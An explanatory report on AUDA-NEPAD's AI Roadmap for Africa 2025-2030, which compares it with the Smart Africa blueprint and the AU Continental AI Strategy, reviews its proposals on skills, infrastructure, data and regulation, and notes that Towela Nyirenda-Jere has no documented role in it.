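# Towela Nyirenda-Jere and the AUDA-NEPAD AI blueprint and roadmap for Africa

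## What are the blueprint and the roadmap, and what is Nyirenda-Jere's part in them?

The *AI Roadmap for Africa 2025-2030* is a plan for how African governments could adopt, regulate and finance artificial intelligence (AI). AUDA-NEPAD, the development agency of the African Union, published it in February 2025 and calls it a blueprint for the continent. The roadmap is easy to confuse with the *AI for Africa Blueprint* (2021), which came from a different organisation. Towela Nyirenda-Jere, an electrical engineer, heads AUDA-NEPAD's Economic Integration Division, but the agency does not list her among the people who produced the roadmap.

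### The institutions

The African Union (AU) is the organisation of Africa's 55 states. African leaders founded it in 2001 and launched it in 2002 to replace the Organisation of African Unity. Heads of state and government make its most important decisions in the AU Assembly. Its secretariat is the African Union Commission in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The AU's development work follows Agenda 2063, a fifty-year plan that began in 2013.

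AUDA-NEPAD is based in Midrand, near Johannesburg in South Africa. NEPAD stands for the New Partnership for Africa's Development, a programme that the AU absorbed. That merger created a planning and coordinating agency in February 2010, which AUDA-NEPAD later succeeded. AUDA-NEPAD helps member states carry out AU policy, and its work falls into four portfolios: natural resources; youth and skills; regional integration, infrastructure and trade; and industrialisation, science, technology and innovation. The AI papers came out of the science and technology work, while Nyirenda-Jere made her career on the infrastructure side.

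The African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET) is a group of senior academics and researchers who advise the AU and its members on new technology. According to AUDA-NEPAD, the panel began with a request from the AU's technical committee on education, science and technology, which wanted guidance for governments on which technologies to watch and on the rules and ethics that should go with them. Ambali, Dugbazah and colleagues, who worked in the panel's secretariat, trace it instead to an instruction from the heads of state and government in 2016. Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then chair of the AU Commission, appointed ten experts in December 2016.

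### The documents in order

Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies that promotes digital development, produced the earlier blueprint, the 2021 *AI for Africa Blueprint*, with South Africa. The International Science Council (2025) lists it as one of the steps in South Africa's adoption of AI. One chapter describes uses of AI by sector, from agriculture and health to energy and climate change. The next is a short "roadmap" for the continent, with sections on joint policymaking, a shared data space, and computing infrastructure. Because this blueprint contains a roadmap and AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap is also called a blueprint, searching for either document is confusing.

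AUDA-NEPAD made its own white paper and the first draft of a roadmap public on 29 February 2024, at an online "AI Dialogue". AUDA-NEPAD's *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa*, an account of the event by the panel's secretariat, credits more than fifty experts with contributions. Two officials presented the papers. Aggrey Ambali, a senior adviser in the agency's science, technology and innovation office, explained the aims of the dialogue and the draft roadmap's six "pillars", or fields of action. Barbara Glover, a programme officer, described the two years of work behind the papers and asked experts for comments.

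Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research in developing countries, supported both papers. According to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, they were meant to coordinate an approach for the whole continent and to serve as a template for governments that needed help writing their own policies. AUDA-NEPAD planned to spend the following months collecting views from policymakers, funders, large technology companies and academics through surveys, workshops and interviews.

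The white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (AUDA-NEPAD, 2024), sets out policy options. The widely circulated copy is dated April 2024, two months after the presentation, so it may be a later version of the text the audience saw in February.

In the draft roadmap, marked "Draft 1.0" and covering 2024 to 2033, AUDA-NEPAD (2024) argued that Africa had fallen behind other regions in AI policy and needed a common one. It relied on an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights that scores how well prepared governments are to adopt AI. In the 2022 edition, the world average was 44.61 points out of 100, while North Africa averaged 38.59 and sub-Saharan Africa 29.38. Mauritius, the highest-ranked African country, scored 53.38 and came 57th in the world. The draft also cited a count of national strategies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group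 of mostly rich countries. The European Union and sixty other countries had some form of AI strategy, and African initiatives were few by comparison. But a research centre at Strathmore Law School in Kenya had counted about 213 AI applications under development in Africa, or for use there, in 2021. This suggests that Africans were already building and buying AI systems while most of their governments had little or no policy for them.

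The AU's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, five months after the presentation. The strategy is a third document, separate from the white paper and the roadmap, and was written by a different part of the AU. According to the African Union (2024), Amani Abou-Zeid, then commissioner for infrastructure and energy, led the work, and Souhila Amazouz, a digital policy officer at the Commission, handled technical coordination. Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam contributed from AUDA-NEPAD, though none of the three is credited in the agency's own roadmap.

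The final roadmap followed in February 2025.

### A change of purpose

The 2024 draft was subtitled "Contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI". The AU did not yet have such a strategy. The draft's imprint page described the contents as work in progress and preliminary research, and carried a disclaimer that the conclusions were the authors' own and did not necessarily represent the view of AUDA-NEPAD or the AU's member states.

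By the following February, the Continental AI Strategy, which the draft was meant to feed into, already existed. AUDA-NEPAD presented the roadmap as a "complementary resource" to the strategy that turns high-level policy into practical steps. It shortened the period from ten years to six, with a first phase up to 2027 and a second from 2028 to 2030. It also added chapters on the timetable and on raising money, neither of which had its own chapter in the draft. The roadmap's imprint page has no disclaimer like the one in the draft.

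However, the six pillars in the roadmap's table of contents are those of the draft, in the same order and nearly the same words: human capital, infrastructure and data, conditions for developing and deploying AI, the economic climate, partnerships, and monitoring. AUDA-NEPAD had set that structure before the AU adopted the strategy that the roadmap is supposed to carry out, so the roadmap may not assign a date and an owner to each of the strategy's commitments. It can still be a good guide to the strategy, since the subjects overlap heavily and the agency had a year to revise the text under each heading.

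It is also hard to tell how much the consultation changed the text. The agency says it held policy dialogues, workshops and expert roundtables across member states and regional economic communities, the regional blocs the AU recognises. It also says it made comparisons with rules and plans from the European Union, Canada and China, among others. The pages on method give no dates, places or attendance for the meetings, and do not link any change in the text to an outside comment.

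### Which "blueprint"?

AUDA-NEPAD writes in the executive summary that the roadmap "serves as a blueprint for the continent's AI-driven future", using as a description the word that is the title of the 2021 Smart Africa document. A mention of "the AI blueprint for Africa" from before February 2025 cannot refer to the final roadmap, and one that involves Smart Africa or the South African government most likely refers to the 2021 document.

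The names are also used more loosely. In a November 2024 allAfrica report on a speech by Tabani Moyo, regional director of the press freedom group MISA, the Continental AI Strategy is called the AU's AI "blueprint". On the roadmap's imprint page, AUDA-NEPAD gives the roadmap a second title that nearly repeats the white paper's and calls it "this Continental Strategy", a name the AU had given to something else seven months earlier. The safest way to identify any of these papers is by its issuer and date.

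### Who produced the roadmap

The agency describes the roadmap both as its own work, guided by APET, and as a product of APET. The acknowledgements list the panel, its secretariat and 27 researchers, and give each researcher's country.

| Role | People credited in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| APET chair | Yaye Kène Gassama |
| APET members | Berhanu Abegaz, Abdallah Daar, Francine Ntoumi, Roseanne Diab, Karim Maredia, Rachel Chikwamba, Shireen Assem, Abubakar Sambo, William Wasswa |
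| APET secretariat | Maria Stella Namyalo, Barbara Glover and Chifundo Kungade (AUDA-NEPAD); Gaokgakala Daniel Lemmenyane (AU Commission) |
| Researchers, South Africa | Vukosi Marivate, Caleb Asiedu, Babu Sena Paul, Samantha Msipa, Justina Dugbazah, Barbara Glover, Nhlawulo Shikwambane, Bhekani Mbuli |
| Researchers, Ghana | Emmanuel Bobobee, Joseph Yaw Berkoh, Darlington Akogo, Derek Kweku Degbe (also Ireland), Abraham Kuuku Sam |
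| Researchers, other African countries | Martin Mubangizi, Rehema Baguma and William Wasswa (Uganda); Ronald Chikati and Freedmore Sidume (Botswana); Michael Zimba and Aggrey Ambali (Malawi); Obichi Obiajunwa and Olumuyiwa Sunday Asaolu (Nigeria); Charlette N'Guessan (Côte d'Ivoire); Kathleen Siminyu (Kenya); Seydina Moussa Ndiaye (Senegal) |
| Researchers, outside Africa | Lydia Elim Andrews (United Arab Emirates); Chinasa T. Okolo (United States) |

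Wasswa and Glover each appear twice, which leaves 39 people. The panel members whose fields the agency gives mostly work in medicine, agricultural genetics or energy. Most of the AI specialists are among the researchers. Marivate works at the University of Pretoria, Siminyu works at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Akogo is listed with companies that apply AI to health and farming. Thirteen of the 27 researchers are listed under South Africa or Ghana. Nine African countries appear in all, none of them in North Africa, though Assem, a panel member, is from an Egyptian institute.

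The 2024 draft also credits 39 people, 38 of whom appear in the roadmap. Monica Idinoba of the AU Commission is listed only in the draft, and Namyalo only in the roadmap. There were more changes to people's roles. The draft's secretariat had eight members, five of them at AUDA-NEPAD, and the roadmap's has four. Ambali, who had opened the launch, is listed in the roadmap only as a researcher with another organisation, as are Dugbazah and Shikwambane. Glover and Kungade are the only two of the agency's five who remain.

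### Nyirenda-Jere's record

Nyirenda-Jere is in neither list. Her field is communications networks and the rules that govern them. She specialised in networking and telecommunications for her doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Kansas, and in internet governance for her master's degree in contemporary diplomacy.

According to an earlier biography from the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy, she worked in the e-Africa Programme, the information and communication technology team of what was then the NEPAD Agency. The team dealt with broadband, digital skills, online services, and the laws and partnerships needed to support them. While there, she obtained observer status for the agency on the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. According to a biography from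 AfriSIG, the African School on Internet Governance, she also started NEPAD's Internet Governance Programme, co-founded the school, and sat on the forum's advisory group in 2014 and 2015. By then she was principal programme officer for regional integration, infrastructure and trade, responsible for policy, law and regulation.

Nyirenda-Jere later worked on cybersecurity. *Dr. Towela Nyirenda Jere*, a profile by the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, where she is a board member, says she led a joint project of the AU and the forum on the AU's behalf. The project was on cyber capacity building, which means helping states acquire the people, laws and institutions to deal with attacks on computer systems. A conference listing on Sessionize says the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded the three-year project. The project assessed what AU member states had and lacked, produced training modules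 on eight priority areas, and formed a network of more than 80 experts from over 37 member states. Nyirenda-Jere also supported work on an African agenda for cyber capacity building, which the continent's ministers for information and communication technology adopted in 2023, and she chairs the committee that coordinates such work in Africa.

Her current division promotes regional integration under Agenda 2063. According to RUSI's *Dr Towela Nyirenda-Jere*, a profile by the British defence and security institute, she leads teams on infrastructure development, energy, and digitalisation and cybersecurity. These areas matter to the roadmap because AI needs data centres, electricity, broadband and secure networks, much of which has to cross borders. With these duties, she could plausibly have commented on drafts, or could take on part of the roadmap's implementation. Neither is documented, and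 the RUSI profile does not mention AI.

No reliable record has come to light of Nyirenda-Jere presenting the blueprint or the roadmap, or making a public statement about AI.

Other officials have spoken for AUDA-NEPAD on the subject. Its chief executive, Bekele-Thomas, gave a keynote address at a digital policy summit in Addis Ababa in August 2024, after the Continental AI Strategy and before the final roadmap. In *AI for Good in Africa* (2024), she asked her audience to picture a single digital infrastructure carrying information across the continent's borders. Glover has spoken more regularly about the papers themselves. After the roadmap came out, she joined a panel on open-source AI by video link from Johannesburg on 26 June 2025. In the transcript, Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* (2025), the moderator introduces her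 as a member of APET who had been central to making AI policy on the continent. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* gives her title as APET's programme officer, which better fits her place in the roadmap's secretariat.

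## What does the roadmap propose for skills, infrastructure, data, research and regulation?

AUDA-NEPAD lists five pillars in the roadmap's executive summary but six in the body, because the body separates the economic climate for AI (investment, tax incentives and trade) from partnerships.

Skills make up the roadmap's first pillar, and infrastructure and data share the second. Most of the regulation is in the third, on developing and deploying AI. Research is spread across the document. The measures on university research and the diaspora are in the first pillar, joint funding is in the fifth, and African-language models come up in a separate chapter on investment. Under each heading, AUDA-NEPAD states a problem in a sentence or two and then lists measures, usually one line each and often without naming who should carry them out.

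### Skills

Africa has too few people with AI training, so AUDA-NEPAD proposes adding AI to every stage of education. Schools would teach AI literacy, computational thinking and data analysis from the primary years. Universities would offer degrees in machine learning and AI ethics, and bring AI into courses on health, farming, business and public policy. Workers would be offered large training programmes, certificates, short intensive courses and apprenticeships. Women who lead research projects could apply for dedicated grants.

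Many African researchers work abroad. AUDA-NEPAD proposes research grants and investment networks to bring back some of their money and expertise, and stronger research centres in Africa for them to join.

The timetable covers less than the pillar proposes. Its training milestones for 2025-2027 cover universities, vocational colleges and teachers, but no milestone in either phase adds AI to the school curriculum, the proposal that would reach the most people.

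AUDA-NEPAD's white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), gives more detail on what schools would need first: internet access, shared computers in schools and community centres, laptops for disadvantaged pupils, and a licensing system for teachers. Its pages on innovation are less reliable. One passage includes a "First Nations and Inuit Youth Employment Strategy" among programmes for young Africans. First Nations and Inuit are Indigenous peoples of Canada, so AUDA-NEPAD appears to have adapted the passage from a Canadian plan. A nearby target of 11 million Africans learning to code by March 2030 does not reappear in the roadmap.

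### Computing power and electricity

Training a large AI model takes high-performance computing, in which many processors work together on one job. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, according to figures cited in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025).

AUDA-NEPAD proposes that universities, research institutions and start-ups share computing centres, and that small firms rent AI services over the internet instead of buying machines. Governments would cut import duties on AI hardware, extend broadband, and support data centres in Africa to reduce reliance on foreign-owned ones. Because most African countries have frequent power cuts, the data centres would run on solar, wind and hydroelectric power, with energy storage and small local grids to keep the supply steady. These measures address electricity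 and carbon emissions but not the water that data centres use for cooling. Segun and colleagues warn that this demand for water could compete with farming in drought-prone countries.

The roadmap does not give sites, capacities or prices for the computing centres, and it sets wider access to supercomputers as a milestone only for 2028-2030. Glover, of the expert panel's secretariat, said at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 that Africa probably would not lead in high-performance computing, or perhaps as a location for data centres, and should look for what it could do better. Her view is hard to reconcile with the roadmap's vision of a self-sufficient AI economy, but it fits the more modest plan for shared machines.

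Open-source models, which their developers publish for others to use and adapt, are cheaper for a start-up than training a model from scratch. AUDA-NEPAD recommends them as a way to rely less on foreign technology. But the forum's panel mostly discussed the Llama models, and start-ups that use those still depend on Meta, an American company.

### Data

Many African countries lack well-organised national datasets for AI. Developers often cannot access the data that do exist because of legal restrictions, incompatible systems or private companies that do not share them. AUDA-NEPAD recommends that governments build national datasets in line with the AU's data policy framework, open up government data, adopt common standards, and agree terms for sharing data with researchers and companies. Cross-border sharing would follow the African Continental Free Trade Area's digital trade protocol, with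 data protection law and encryption standards as safeguards.

AUDA-NEPAD wants data to stay under African control and also to move easily between African countries. These goals are compatible if control means keeping data on the continent. But a government that required health records to stay on servers within its own borders would block much of that movement, and the roadmap has no rule for that case.

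Countries also differ in their data laws and strategies. In the white paper, AUDA-NEPAD counted 33 countries with data protection laws that in some way address automated decisions. Only Nigeria had a draft national data strategy, and Uganda had started on one. Glover told the forum that innovators still could not get the data they needed, despite supportive policies on paper.

### Research

Many African governments lack the money and expertise to support AI research alone, so AUDA-NEPAD proposes that public agencies, companies and research institutions fund projects together. Universities and technology companies would also train researchers through centres of excellence, which would expand in 2028-2030 along with fellowships and exchanges. One measure mentions both "encouraging" corporate funding programmes and "requiring" multinationals to invest in building African skills, so it is unclear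 whether companies' contributions would be voluntary or mandatory.

The white paper distinguishes research laboratories from centres of excellence. Makerere University's AI laboratory in Uganda, for example, studies language processing and crop disease. A centre of excellence looks for practical uses of AI and takes projects from small trials to wider use. The white paper also proposes a single African AI research institute working across several countries. In the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD calls more generally for research institutes across the continent.

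African-language models get one line in the investment chapter. Language technology appears again among the 2028-2030 milestones, partly as translation tools for trade and legal agreements. AUDA-NEPAD does not name any languages or say how to test the models. The choice of languages matters because companies may concentrate on the most profitable ones and create a new hierarchy, as Segun and colleagues point out. They propose standard tests in at least 25 African languages.

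### Regulation

Most AU member states have no dedicated AI policy, which leaves companies unsure of the rules. AUDA-NEPAD recommends that governments start by amending their existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and intellectual property to take account of AI. The white paper adds competition law, since firms might use AI to collude or to abuse a dominant position. It also discusses liability law, which settles who pays when a product causes harm. The roadmap mentions liability only in a list of subjects on which governments need legal frameworks.

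The roadmap proposes new oversight that would sort AI applications into high-, medium- and low-risk tiers, each with its own level of supervision. It does not define the tiers, give examples or list the duties for each, and it has no category for banned uses. The white paper compares three foreign models, all of which are more specific on these points.

| Model | What it covers | What it involves |
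|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2021 proposal) | Bans uses with unacceptable risk and regulates high-risk systems | An official assessment and certificate for high-risk systems; a voluntary code for the rest |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act (2022 proposal) | Automated systems that make critical decisions, at companies with turnover above $50 million, equity above $250 million or data on over 1 million users | Impact assessments before and after deployment |
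| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (2019, revised 2020) | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Self-assessment, with human oversight matched to the risk |
| AUDA-NEPAD roadmap (2025) | AI applications in three undefined tiers | Certification before deployment, with no separate duties for each tier |

The roadmap's certification standards would require developers to follow ethical principles before deploying a system. Yet AUDA-NEPAD calls the scheme self-regulatory, and its next measure lets each industry develop its own rules within the wider law. The roadmap does not explain how compulsory certification would fit with these industry codes. The white paper says certification needs clear standards, a method of assessment, and a body that issues certificates after doing its own checks or verifying a company's self-assessment.

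In the white paper, AUDA-NEPAD also argues for self-regulation on grounds of speed and cost. An industry can change a code of conduct faster than a parliament can change a law, and regulators can then concentrate on the most serious problems. The agency would reserve new binding rules for concerns that markets and voluntary codes cannot handle. But one of its own examples, the United Kingdom, shows a weakness in leaving rules to each sector. The UK chose that approach in 2018, ran into overlaps and inconsistencies, and later proposed common rules in areas such as data protection and human rights.

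The roadmap also proposes transparency audits, to check that automated decisions are fair, unbiased and explainable, and regulatory sandboxes, where start-ups could try out AI models under a regulator's supervision. According to the white paper, a company in a sandbox agrees a testing plan with the authorities and follows it for a limited time. AUDA-NEPAD expects sandboxes to reassure investors as well. It also uses "sandbox" for governments testing their own AI rules before applying them widely. Under the timetable, sandboxes would open by 2027 in health, education, finance and agriculture. Mauritius already had a sandbox licence for AI activities that existing rules did not properly cover.

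### An X-ray tool under these rules

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Data protection law would apply to the patients' images. The program would probably count as high-risk, since a missed case could leave someone untreated and infectious. But the roadmap does not specify whether the company, the health ministry or a national AI council would decide this. It also attaches no duties to the high-risk tier, so the company still wouldn't know what to do after the program was classified.

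The company might then try the program in a few hospitals through a sandbox, which could reveal problems that a test on stored images would miss. Segun and colleagues note that developers often rely on models trained mainly on European and American data, and that unreliable electricity can shut down diagnostic tools when clinicians need them. The roadmap has no rule on who would compensate a patient harmed during the trial, or on what result would count as a pass.

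The company would next need certification, but the roadmap leaves unclear who would issue the certificate, whether one country would accept another's, and whether the company would need a new one after updating the program. The standards are based on ethical principles, and AUDA-NEPAD sets no minimum for accuracy, such as the share of tuberculosis cases the program must detect. A doctor might have to confirm every result, as in the strictest of the Singapore framework's three levels of human oversight, but AUDA-NEPAD did not include those levels in the roadmap.

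Once the program is in use, an audit could find that it works worse for some groups of patients. AUDA-NEPAD does not specify who would carry out the audit, how often, or whether the public would see the results. The roadmap proposes no penalty for selling an uncertified program or failing an audit, and no complaints procedure for patients. In the white paper, the agency asked who is at fault when an algorithm causes harm and said African countries needed to settle the question, but the roadmap did not answer it a year later.

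### Are the recommendations only high-level?

The legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, write that the roadmap "merely provides high-level recommendations on governance". They discuss it in only a sentence or two, in an article mainly about the AU's Continental AI Strategy and similar national documents. They argue more broadly that African governments will fall behind other regions unless they turn the goals in their strategies into laws and institutions.

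The X-ray example mostly supports them. AUDA-NEPAD's recommendations go beyond general principles, naming specific instruments and giving dates and sectors for some, but a regulator could not apply any of the recommendations as written. Ethiopia's draft AI law, which Yilma and Wodajo also discuss, is much more specific. It would ban certain systems, define the regulatory powers of the country's AI institute, and impose criminal penalties.

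Some vagueness is normal at this stage, since a development agency's roadmap is not a law. Yilma and Wodajo themselves trace the EU's AI Act back to strategy papers from 2018. Governments with very different legal systems may also prefer broad recommendations that they can adapt. However, AUDA-NEPAD presents the roadmap as the document that turns policy into clear steps, and it could have included the more detailed material on certification, sandboxes and liability from its own earlier white paper.

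The vagueness could also leave AI rules inconsistent between countries. CIPESA (2024), an African organisation that works on internet policy, described AI regulation on the continent as disparate and expected the white paper to make it more coherent. But under the roadmap, two neighbouring countries could both adopt three risk tiers and still put the same X-ray program in different ones. Yilma and Wodajo add that, without a clear continental model, governments are likely to copy European rules that may not suit them.

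### AI safety and the case for development first

The term "AI safety" appears twice in the roadmap, once in a description of the EU's AI Act and once in a list of subjects on which a proposed advisory council would give guidance. The roadmap does discuss some related problems, mainly bias, misuse of data and cybersecurity.

Segun and colleagues, writing six months later, describe a much wider range of risks, including harm to whole economies. Some risks come from deliberate misuse, such as election disinformation, fraud with cloned voices, and fake sexual images of women, and others from systems that fail or work badly for Africans. Kenya has almost two million digital workers by one industry estimate, and automation threatens the outsourced office work that several African countries have tried to attract. AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap includes retraining but treats AI mainly as a source of jobs,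 and its sample indicators cover the jobs AI creates but not those it removes.

The difference is clearest in surveillance. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear their governments will use facial recognition against opponents. AUDA-NEPAD's plans for 2028-2030 include more AI in digital identity systems, with biometric checks, and "predictive governance" in areas such as justice and taxation. The roadmap calls for privacy protection and fairness checks, but it lists no banned uses and states no risk tier for policing and identity systems, so it sets no firm limit on how governments may use these systems.

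African countries had done little work on AI safety that the roadmap could build on. In a global index cited by Segun and colleagues, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, though the data end in November 2023 and miss later efforts. The Continental AI Strategy includes technical standards for safety, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The roadmap's certification standards partly match the strategy's technical standards. The roadmap includes an annual AI trade show, but no safety conference or peace and security group. Segun and colleagues go further than the strategy and propose an African AI safety institute to test locally developed models and study risks in the region, along with an early warning system for large-scale threats.

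The case for putting development first is serious. The moderator of the Internet Governance Forum session said that over half of Africa's people are not connected to the internet, and Glover argued that young people should not have to wait for governments to catch up on infrastructure before using AI. Adil Suleiman of the African Union said the continent had to build the basics and AI at the same time. Kojo Boakye of Meta worried that talk of control would hold back young innovators, though his company benefits when they adopt its models. AUDA-NEPAD had warned in the white paper that too much regulation could stifle innovation and enable political abuse. Delay can also lead to deaths, because if a clinic with no radiologist doesn't use an imperfect X-ray program, its X-rays may go unread.

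Segun and colleagues want safety work to proceed alongside AI adoption, because the same failure can do more damage where institutions are weak and resources scarce. They do not ask governments to hold AI back. Suleiman's argument for doing everything at once also supports working on safety and adoption together. A clinic without a radiologist would struggle to notice a diagnostic program's mistakes, so someone needs to test the program on local patients before the clinic relies on it. The roadmap schedules both AI diagnostic pilots and health sandboxes for 2025-2027, but does not require the pilots to go through the sandboxes.

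## How are member states meant to use the roadmap alongside their national AI strategies?

A government drawing up national AI rules can work from two continental documents. The Continental AI Strategy sets out the policy AU ministers adopted in July 2024, and AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap offers steps and dates for carrying it out. Neither document changes national law. Each government still has to write its own strategy and take any new laws through its parliament.

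### What each document can require

The African Union (AU) Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at a meeting in Accra, Ghana. Its adoption gives it political weight, but the strategy is not a treaty that states sign and ratify. It gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domesticating it, which means turning it into national plans. The chapter on implementation sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. The AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, allows sanctions against states that fail to comply with the union's decisions and policies, but the chapter does not invoke that power, and the AU seems very unlikely to use it over a missing AI strategy.

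The roadmap has less standing because it is the work of an agency and its expert panel, and it does not record adoption by the Executive Council or the Assembly. AUDA-NEPAD calls it a "practical guide" that governments can fit to their own priorities. Some of the wording is firmer, such as the statement that member states "will develop and enforce" AI policies in the first phase, but the roadmap has no penalties for states that do not comply.

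A state that ignores both documents mainly risks missing out on help from the AU. The AU plans to offer training and technical assistance and to raise money for carrying out national AI strategies, but that money is of little use to a country without a strategy. The state could also end up with rules that don't match its neighbours'.

National strategies are usually not law either. They commit a government politically, but the next government can drop them. Companies and public bodies have enforceable duties only once parliament passes a law or a regulator issues rules under one.

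### Where the roadmap adds to the strategy and where it repeats it

The strategy covers five areas: gaining the benefits of AI, reducing its risks, building capabilities such as skills and computing power, cooperating across borders, and attracting investment. A later chapter adds governance as a sixth. The AU lists fifteen fields of action under these headings, and they include most of the roadmap's subjects.

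| Subject | Continental AI Strategy (2024) | AUDA-NEPAD roadmap (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | First phase in 2025-2026, review in 2027, second phase from 2028 | First phase in 2025-2027, second phase in 2028-2030 |
| Existing laws | Nine kinds of law to enforce or amend, with examples of gaps | Three examples of laws to amend |
| National oversight | Councils, plus independent bodies that enforce standards and give access to redress | Councils |
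| Government purchasing | Standards to promote fair and inclusive AI | Contracts that favour AI products |
| Trials | Small projects in public services, starting in selected countries | Pilots in farming, education and health care by 2027 |
| Tracking progress | Readiness index and online dashboard | Readiness index and online dashboard |

The roadmap mainly adds dates, named pilots, certification for AI systems, suggested sums of money, and a list of who does what. The strategy already included national councils, sandboxes, the readiness index and the dashboard.

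The African Union's strategy is often more specific about regulation than the roadmap, although AUDA-NEPAD wrote the roadmap to be the practical document. The African Union suggests that governments check whether they have rules for approving AI as a medical device. A lack of such rules would affect a company selling an X-ray program to hospitals, for example. The AU also proposes public registers of the AI systems in use, with details of any incidents and how to complain. Neither proposal is in the roadmap, so a ministry drafting rules would need both documents.

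The two also differ on government purchasing. The AU wants AI systems to meet set standards before public bodies buy them, while AUDA-NEPAD wants contracts to favour AI. A health ministry could do both by preferring AI products that meet the standards. But a ministry that followed only the roadmap could choose a worse product because it used AI.

The AU planned to review its strategy in 2027 and base the second phase on the results. But AUDA-NEPAD set its milestones for 2028-2030 in advance, and the roadmap does not mention the review. If the AU changes its priorities in 2027, governments that planned around the roadmap may have to revise their plans.

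The AU also asked its Commission, not AUDA-NEPAD, to write a five-year implementation plan that accounted for the large differences between member states. AUDA-NEPAD does not present the roadmap as that plan, and the roadmap has a single timetable for all 55 states.

### What a government would do, in order

AUDA-NEPAD does not give governments one numbered list of duties. The duties are spread across the pillars, the timetable and the chapter on governance, but together they suggest a sequence:

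1. Write a national AI strategy, or revise the existing one, in line with the Continental AI Strategy. AUDA-NEPAD also wants governments to set aside money for infrastructure and training.
2. Amend existing laws to cover AI.
3. Set up a national AI council to oversee the policy and give the government technical advice.
4. Open regulatory sandboxes.
5. Run pilots. The examples include smart irrigation for farms, digital tutoring in basic reading and arithmetic, and tools that predict outbreaks of disease. Governments would measure the results before expanding a pilot to the whole country.
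6. Track progress, review AI policy every year, and report to the AU.

The order matters because the earlier steps protect people during the later ones. For example, a government that started a diagnostic pilot before updating its data protection law could expose patients' records to uses the law did not anticipate. But AUDA-NEPAD puts regulation, sandboxes and pilots in the same 2025-2027 phase. A country starting from nothing would have to do them at almost the same time or fall behind the timetable.

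The roadmap is also unclear about where governments should send their reports. In the method chapter, AUDA-NEPAD "encouraged" them to report to the "AU STYIP Secretariat", apparently the office for the second ten-year plan under Agenda 2063. In the monitoring chapter, the reports go to an "AU AI Secretariat", which the roadmap mentions nowhere else.

### Who is responsible for what

AUDA-NEPAD gives itself the lead role. It would coordinate the work, raise money, train officials and track AI use across the continent. The AU Commission and the regional economic communities (RECs) share a list of duties: writing standard policies, bringing national rules closer together, helping governments learn from each other, and checking that national strategies fit the continental ones. Governments write and enforce the rules, pay for infrastructure, and bring AI into public services. Companies and universities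 do most of the research and much of the training.

This division leaves some overlap, since AUDA-NEPAD would monitor the adoption of AI while the Commission and the RECs would monitor the adoption of AI policy. The roadmap does not specify which of them would approach a government that had fallen behind, or how the Commission and the RECs would divide their joint list.

The main source for AUDA-NEPAD's lead role is also its own document. The strategy's implementation chapter refers only to the AU's "Implementing Agencies" without naming a lead, although the role is a natural one for AUDA-NEPAD, as the AU's agency for carrying out policy.

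### How far governments had got by October 2025

In July 2024, the African Union counted six countries with a separate AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Others, including Kenya and South Africa, were dealing with AI as part of wider plans for new technology.

The number had grown by the following year, when Shehu and Onunwa (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, reviewed national AI policies for Column Content, a content and research studio. They used twelve criteria in four groups:

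- **Design:** whether the country has a finished strategy, how specific it is, and whether an institution is in charge of it.
- **Implementation:** the budget, public participation, and projects under way.
- **Accountability:** laws, ethics and monitoring.
- **Outside engagement:** regional work, international work and foreign investment.

The maximum score is 24, or two points per criterion.

| Score out of 24 | Countries |
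|---|---|
| 20 | Egypt, Ethiopia |
| 19 | Kenya, Mauritius, South Africa |
| 18 | Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia |
| 16-17 | Ghana (17), Algeria, Lesotho, Rwanda (16 each) |
| 13-15 | Côte d'Ivoire (15), Mauritania (14), Benin, Tanzania (13 each) |
| 8-12 | Cameroon (12), Namibia (11), Burkina Faso (10), Zimbabwe (9), Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon (8 each) |
| Below 8 | Republic of Congo (6), Botswana (3) |

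The review has some careless errors. Shehu and Onunwa say it covers twenty countries but score 24, and they give Tanzania 10 points in one paragraph of its profile and 13 at the end. They also say about 34 other countries have no AI policy, which would bring the total to 58, three more than the number of AU members. Small differences in score therefore mean little, though the gap between Egypt and Botswana is too large to be a mistake.

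Few governments had a dedicated multi-year budget for AI, and most strategies had no indicators for measuring progress. According to Shehu and Onunwa, no country had a binding AI law, although their profile of Mauritius mentions 2021 rules on financial advice given by AI. Even Ethiopia, one of the two top scorers, had no clear indicators in its AI policy and no law specific to AI.

National AI budgets varied widely. Zambia had set aside about $335,000 for regulation, training and public awareness. Ethiopia gave its AI institute about $7.7 million for one year, a rise of 42%, and Senegal estimated that its 2024-2028 plan would cost about $46 million. Kenya's figure was $1.1 billion up to 2030, mostly for infrastructure, but Shehu and Onunwa call it a commitment in one place and an estimate in another.

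By these findings, many governments had reached the first of the roadmap's six steps, and some had gone straight to pilots. Governments were weakest at amending laws and reporting progress. The roadmap could help with reporting, since AUDA-NEPAD suggests indicators such as the share of national income spent on AI research. It is less helpful for amending laws, where a government would do better to start from the strategy's longer list.

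### Strategies from before and after the continental documents

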